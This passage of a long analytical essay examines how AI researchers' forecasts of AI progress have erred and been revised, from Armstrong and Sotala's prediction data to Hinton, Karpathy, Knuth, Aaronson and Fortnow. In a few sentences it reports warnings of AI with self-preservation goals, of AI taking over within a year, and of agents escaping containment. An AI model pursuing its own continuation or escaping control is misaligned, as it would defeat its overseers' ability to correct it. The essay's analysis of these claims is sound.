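A list of famous inventions or famous disappointments can't show how often practitioners misjudge timing, or in which direction, even if every detail is accurate. If 100 teams working on different inventions all say that success is decades away, and ten succeed within five years while the other 90 forecasts prove right, a writer who starts from famous inventions will find only the ten mistakes. A writer who starts from famous disappointments will get the opposite impression, because these attract attention when someone has promised too much.

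Good forecasts also make dull stories. In 2016, a year after the remark about his son, Urmson said that driverless cars might be three years away in some places and 30 in others, a forecast that has held up well so far.

### Counting the predictions

A fairer test needs forecasts that nobody chose for being wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, made the best-known attempt for AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the paper and found 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single "median AI" date and compared it with the date of the prediction.

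Armstrong and Sotala found that experts disagreed widely, and that the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. *AI timeline predictions*, an early presentation of the data, suggests the cynical explanation that this is long enough for people to forget what the forecaster said. They also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

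Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) most quoted conclusion was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. The column listed 62 such predictions and 33 others, which exactly matched the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. An expert who gave reasons was therefore counted as a non-expert, and Brooks and four other people appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about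 what his coding meant.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The people furthest from the field were the most pessimistic, as the public was in LEAP. But futurists, most of whom didn't build AI either, were nearly as optimistic as AGI researchers, who had chosen to work on AGI and presumably thought it achievable.

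The samples are also very small. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would mean that only four of the eight "others" were beyond 75 years. A random draw of eight from those 58 predictions would include at least four that late about 7 percent of the time.

Like jessicata's list, the database probably overrepresents people who expected something dramatic. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted Donald Michie's early-1970s survey of computer scientists as a single prediction, although it covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions made before 1980. Those public predictions were too early, but most of Michie's respondents apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Simon and Minsky may therefore have been unusual among the practitioners of their time.

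In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' earlier forecasts of energy technology costs in 2019 with the actual costs. The experts had underestimated progress in almost every technology. Simple models that extended past trends also underestimated it, but they came closer. In the XPT, by contrast, experts expected green hydrogen to become cheap much faster than it did.

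## Researchers who changed their view after 2022

Wilbur Wright described how a disappointing summer made him doubt that anyone would fly in his lifetime. Since 2022 many AI researchers have explained why they changed their minds, and most of the famous ones now expect faster progress than they used to. If daily contact with failures had similarly held their forecasts down, we would expect some of them to mention it. A few come close, but most give other reasons, and several people who know the failures just as well still have their doubts.

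### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for about half a century when he left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or longer. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said. A few days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. In March, however, he had told CBS that until recently he expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. The two remarks describe slightly different kinds of AI, but they also show how hard it is to establish what someone believed before changing his mind.

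Hinton changed his view mainly because he had a new theory of how these systems compare with brains. He had long assumed that neural networks would improve as researchers made them more like the brain. But he told MIT Technology Review that May that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, even though the largest language models had at most about one trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion. "So maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us," he said. Copies of a digital model can also pool what each learns, which people can do only slowly, by talking. He was also impressed that PaLM, a Google language model, had explained why a joke was funny. He didn't say that failures had misled him, and his 2016 forecast about radiologists had greatly overestimated AI progress.

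At about the same time, Yoshua Bengio, who then led a large AI research institute in Montreal and had shared a Turing Award with Hinton, revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and others had thought it was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could take from a few years to a few decades. He said he changed his view because systems like ChatGPT had made such a giant leap that people had trouble telling whether they were talking to a machine.

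Much of what the two men have said since concerns danger rather than speed. Rao, in Popular Science, reports that both expressed regrets about a field they see as spiralling out of control. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), Bengio warned in May 2026 that companies might cause human extinction by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own. In an August 2023 essay, Bengio attributed his earlier neglect of the dangers partly to people's reluctance to think that their own work might do harm. That bias comes from being close to the work, but it has nothing to do with seeing AI fail.

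*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress would take months. According to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, the 22 researchers thought that within two years AI could take over most complex AI research projects, including ones that now take months. They based this partly on a trend at Anthropic, where the share of research tasks that AI finished by itself under human supervision had risen from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

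Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, used to look for failures in neural networks, though he doesn't build them. In The Economist in June 2022, he described the nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. He concluded that GPT-3 had a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath its flashy surface.

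A year later he told a podcast that it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had never ruled out computers matching human intelligence, but had thought the goal was too distant to worry about. A long series of successes in chess, Go, translation and conversation, coming faster and faster, changed his mind. This roughly fits the claim about practitioners, since he had given weight to one model's errors and later gave more weight to the trend. But he was afraid of AI before he saw those errors. In 2014 he told Google engineers that their work terrified him, at a meeting his former doctoral student Melanie Mitchell describes at the start of her 2019 book on AI. He also went on finding faults in AI systems while expecting their successors to overtake people. In 2023 he criticised GPT-4's imitation of his prose in an article for The Atlantic.

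### Chollet's puzzles and Karpathy's agents

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of visual puzzles called ARC in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule, which the solver has to work out and apply. Chollet designed them so that memorised answers wouldn't help. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o solved only 5 percent in 2024. In June 2024, Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models had drawn attention away from other ideas.

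That December OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump in capability, though he noted that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. In August 2025 he said he had shortened his forecast for AGI from ten years to five because the newer models could adapt to problems they hadn't seen before. He had watched AI fail on the same test for five years, so the change was unmistakable when a new method supplied the missing ability. Engineers who move on to a harder task after each success have no comparable record of results on a single test.

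Andrej Karpathy is the clearest example of a researcher whose experience with AI failures lengthened his forecast. He led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that AGI was still about a decade away and that coding agents had been little help on a recent project because they kept misunderstanding unusual code. He thought his forecasts were five to ten times as pessimistic as those at a San Francisco party for AI researchers, but still optimistic compared with those of people who deny that AI is advancing.

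Part of his reasoning came from driverless cars. Karpathy had taken a nearly perfect ride in a Waymo car about ten years earlier, and the company had needed most of the time since then to turn it into a service. He explained the delay by saying that each further "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work. The number of nines is

N = −log₁₀(error rate),

so a system that succeeds 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99.999 percent of the time has five. If every nine takes equal work, engineers who have built an impressive demonstration at 90 percent have done only a fifth of the job.

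By late January 2026 Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents. He wrote that in November he had done about 80 percent of his coding by hand and 20 percent with agents, and that in December the proportions had reversed. He called it the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming. The agents still made mistakes, but these were now the subtle conceptual errors of a hasty junior developer rather than simple syntax errors, and he advised people to watch the agents closely on any code they cared about. In February he added that coding agents had basically not worked until December.

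These later remarks are about how well AI can program, and Karpathy didn't give a new date for AGI in them. He judged the agents by using them in both October and January, and they had improved by January.

### Other changes of mind through use

A writer at the University of Maryland's COMBINE Lab went through the same sequence more slowly. In *A skeptic's guide to generative AI coding* (2026), the writer recalls giving early tools programming projects from university courses. The tools either failed or produced work that would have embarrassed an undergraduate, and the writer became "quite outspoken" about their mistakes. One early success, highly optimised code that proved useful in the lab's software, went to "the back of my mind". Meanwhile, respected colleagues were starting to use the tools, and a few successes eventually changed the writer's opinion.

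This account partly supports the claim that working closely with AI failures makes practitioners underestimate progress. The writer remembered many failures, set one success aside and was slow to revise the overall judgment. But the early judgment may have been right about the early tools, and the remedy was to use newer tools.

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety at Redwood Research, gave a more exact account of his error. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, and now expected it to be a decent amount faster. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he reports that on large software tasks whose results are easy to check, AI's time horizon seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected a gap of about four times. His estimate for these tasks was therefore too low by a factor of five, and at METR's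 doubling time of seven months that is

7 × log₂(5) ≈ 16 months of progress.

Greenblatt also explains how underestimating AI's current abilities can lead a forecaster to underestimate its rate of progress. If AI is already more useful for AI research than the forecaster thinks, it is also speeding up that research more than the forecaster thinks. For most of AI's history, the first error did not lead to the second in this way, because programs did nothing to improve their successors. A practitioner who underrates today's tools can no longer assume that the resulting forecast will be only slightly late.

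Some insiders have instead come to expect AGI later. A senior employee of an AI company told the presenter of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* that he had lengthened his forecast. Companies had trained models to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and he had thought the skill might spread to tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event. When it didn't, he ruled out one route to very rapid progress. The presenter noted that many people thought this was already changing with the newest coding agents.

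This employee had early access to new models, knew how engineers trained them and saw what they couldn't do. The failure made him expect slower progress. It isn't clear that he was wrong. AI has since improved quickly on freelance projects, which are hard to check by computer, but its greatest successes are still in mathematics.

### Knuth, Gasarch and Fortnow

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, changed his mind without using the model himself. In April 2023, he set 20 questions for ChatGPT. cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* reports that ChatGPT made up the chapter structure of a novel, and that Knuth concluded it was learning "how to fake it". On February 27, 2026, he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. In *Claude’s Cycles* (Knuth, 2026), he called the news a shock and wrote that he would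 have to rethink his view of generative AI at some point.

The problem was to divide the links of a network of m³ points into three loops, each passing through every point once. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave it to Claude and watched it work. The first 30 attempts produced partial ideas and dead ends, and some earlier results were lost in restarts after random errors. The 31st, about an hour after the start, produced a method that worked for every odd m Stappers tried, and Knuth then proved that it works for all odd m. When Stappers moved on to even values, Claude got stuck and eventually couldn't write and run its own test programs correctly.

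Stappers saw far more AI failures than Knuth did, but those failures were out of date within a week. By March 4, another friend of Knuth's had a program written by an OpenAI model that worked for the even values he tested from 8 upwards. Soon afterwards, a newer model wrote a 14-page proof that the method was correct. Knuth commented on what AI can do now and made no forecast.

Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, has left a better record of his forecasts about the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no practical method can approximate the answer even slightly better than present methods do. In the blog's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he recalls thinking in 2006 that someone would prove it by 2011, and in 2016 that someone would prove it by 2026. In January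 2026 he expected a proof in 10 to 20 years, "not 7 months". OpenAI released one in October, among 372 results. His first forecast was at least 15 years too early and his last was between about 9 and 19 years too late, so one constant bias would not easily explain both.

The people who knew the conjecture best could easily have mistaken the proof for a failure, even though a computer had checked it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards proving the conjecture for most of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her first impression that the proof read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", with unclear steps and earlier work mentioned without explanation.

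Fortnow's case is unusual because he could quote his own earlier published views. In 2022 he wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, and that researchers were a long way from his dream of an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. By January 2025, in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), he expected AI to verify well-written proofs in the "near future". In November 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that he had "failed to imagine" that AI would find the proofs itself in less than five years.

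In the 2022 passage, Fortnow described a current AI failure alongside a forecast that proved too slow, which fits the claim that working closely with failures makes practitioners underestimate progress. But he didn't say that the failure caused the forecast, and he even suggested combining machine learning with mathematical software to get around it.

### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

Fortnow and Scott Aaronson have both studied computational complexity for decades and write for the same readers. The biggest open question in their field is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Both think the answer is no, written P ≠ NP. In late 2026 they drew opposite conclusions about how soon a proof will come.

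Aaronson came round to AI in steps. In a September 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he described getting a wrong answer from GPT-5. He told the model how he knew it was wrong, and after a few rounds it helped him with a proof. At the time, he thought AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper. On November 19, 2026, someone at a dinner asked him whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers, was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. The next morning he woke to news of a proof, as he recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

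Three days after that, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The next day OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n to the power 9/4. Researchers knew how to lower such an exponent by finding faster methods, but they had hardly any way to show that no faster method exists. Aaronson had never expected a proof of this kind to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, which also requires ruling out every possible fast method. He wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt "for the first time ever, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far."

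Eight days later, Fortnow wrote that he would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he argues that researchers don't understand computation well enough to find one. They don't know why neural networks can do what they do, and a proof would have to show that no possible network, and no other efficient program, can solve certain problems. He compares using language models on the question to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

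A reader called Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. He argued that anyone sure that AI will fail must then also be sure that people would fail if they had centuries. He mentioned the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, which must also have looked hopeless, since a proof had to exclude every possible arrangement. Fortnow thinks the necessary ideas are missing and that AI won't produce them by itself, while Patrick expects that enough research will produce them. Knowing more about AI's everyday mistakes would do little to settle this disagreement.

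Two reasonable people can also see the same evidence and still disagree widely. Suppose the November results were five times as likely if a proof of P ≠ NP is near as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who had put the chance of a nearby proof at 20 percent should raise it to 56 percent, while someone who had started at 2 percent should raise it only to 9. Aaronson is somewhat closer to AI, because he spent two years working on safety at OpenAI. But both know the problem thoroughly, and neither has softened his view because of distance from the work. The question is still open, so nobody can say which of them has misjudged it.

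### The revisions of November 2026

Many forecasts shortened within two weeks of November 5, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If AI caused about 80 percent of the doubling in speed that METR estimated, AI alone had made progress at Anthropic faster by a factor of

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

The report led the AI 2027 forecasters to move their already unusually early predictions even earlier. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. By this they mean AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. A year earlier, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, saying that AGI would come "around 2030".

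Paul Christiano, who once led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, changed his view more. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he gave a 40 percent chance that by 2040 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon and said that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Patel also shortened his forecast that month.

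None of these people had been working inside Anthropic, and they changed their minds because of a report from people with access. Readers had to take much of the report on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but complained that people were "fixing their failure to update previously", since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing similar progress for months. By his account, they had underestimated progress because they hadn't believed the companies, which is closer to distrust of other people's reports than to too much firsthand experience of AI failures.

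Karthik Tadepalli had written a guide to METR's report that largely confirmed its findings, but by November 22 he had become less comfortable with that position. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. It provides no evidence on whether an AI that excels at research could soon match top experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect. He also thinks Anthropic may have sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments.

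Ege Erdil was also less persuaded. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. ESPAI's researchers had expected this within about six years of 2016.

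### Researchers who kept their doubts

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, led AI research at Meta for a decade and left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. He has argued for years that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the physical world. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a year, ChatGPT could answer a question about what happens to the object. LeCun didn't change his view, and in January 2026 he told the Financial Times that language models were a dead end for superintelligence.

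LeCun's forecast is less pessimistic than his reputation suggests. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, which isn't very far from Chollet's forecast before he changed his mind. LeCun disagrees with OpenAI and Anthropic mainly about which method will succeed, and a survey of only his opinion of language models would not show this.

Gary Marcus, who mostly tests AI from outside the companies that build it, also bases his doubts on a theory that neural networks generalise unreliably and need help from symbolic methods. He has tied this theory to checkable predictions. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task was to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, much like Fortnow's dream task.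 Another was to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. A year later he predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was wrong to call Eric Schmidt's prediction about AI mathematicians a fantasy, but that error doesn't settle the bet.

Mitchell has seen many AI failures because she designs tests to find them, but she sometimes finds that a system is more capable than its score suggests. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave models puzzles like Chollet's and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When the puzzles were in text, the best models scored about as well as people, but often by relying on superficial shortcuts. When the puzzles were pictures, scores fell sharply, although the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Judging by scores alone would overrate the models on text and underrate them on pictures. Her recent essay in The Yale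 Review describes the same unevenness between advanced and elementary mathematics. She and Hofstadter built AI programs together in the 1980s and share many ideas about thought, but she hasn't come to expect, as he has, that machines will soon eclipse people.

Rodney Brooks has changed his view least. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews every year. One is that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog will not appear before 2048. In September 2025 he argued that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous by learning from videos, because human hands depend on touch, which the videos don't record. He makes a similar argument about adoption in his 2026 essay on the slow spread of new technology. He has built robots for most of his life, and the year's results in mathematics have little bearing on these forecasts. Erdil's prediction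 about folding laundry is more directly relevant and can be checked in a year.

### Sorting the reasons

Many of these people gave more than one reason. The table sorts those who changed their minds by the main one.

| Main reason | Who gave it | Bearing on the practitioner claim |
|---|---|---|
| A new capability | Bengio, Chollet, Knuth, Fortnow, Aaronson | Weak, since someone who had seen few failures could have been just as surprised |
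| A changed theory of how the systems work | Hinton | Almost none |
| Attention to trends or measured speed | Hofstadter, Lifland and colleagues | Would support the claim if failures had hidden the trend, but none of them says so |
| Hands-on use | Karpathy, the Maryland writer, Greenblatt | Counts against the idea that use itself misleads |

Nobody in the table reports having stopped working with the systems, looked at the trend, and realised that daily failures had kept their old forecast too low. Such a report would be the best support for the idea that working closely with AI failures makes practitioners underestimate progress. Karpathy and the Maryland writer say that failures had lowered their opinion of AI, but both raised it again by using better models. If use itself misled people, more of it should have left them as doubtful as before. Their accounts fit a narrower claim, that people's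 opinions can lag behind when AI improves faster than they try new versions.

People whose opinions lag behind the evidence tend to keep revising them in the same direction. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence can't predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to shorten a forecast next year should shorten it now. Kokotajlo's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, following the evidence. Stephanie Chan, by contrast, has said that AI surprises her every few months, however often she updates, which suggests that each of her revisions is too small. Outsiders' forecasts can lag too. Critics accused Todd of believing company hype in March 2025, and he later decided that even his forecast from that time had been too slow.

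Famous changes of mind are also a selected sample, because journalists interview pioneers who have become alarmed but rarely those whose views have stayed the same. ESPAI, a survey of ordinary researchers, shows that the shift in 2023 went well beyond a few famous people, but AI Impacts did not follow the same individuals or ask why their forecast dates had changed. Career choices also separate researchers by outlook. Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2025) that researchers who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them. A sceptical professor and a confident engineer may therefore have disagreed before either had seen many failures.

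People also explain their changes of mind after they know how things turned out. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have named AI agents escaping containment and solving a Millennium Prize problem as the time to panic. He says both have now happened, and that people who dismiss them keep changing the test. A condition set in advance is much better evidence than a reason found later, but Aaronson is reconstructing this one from memory. In an interview with AXRP (2023), he described his own earlier attitude to AI risk as neither endorsement nor dismissal. Fortnow published his 2022 passage before anyone knew the answer, so it doesn't rely on hindsight.
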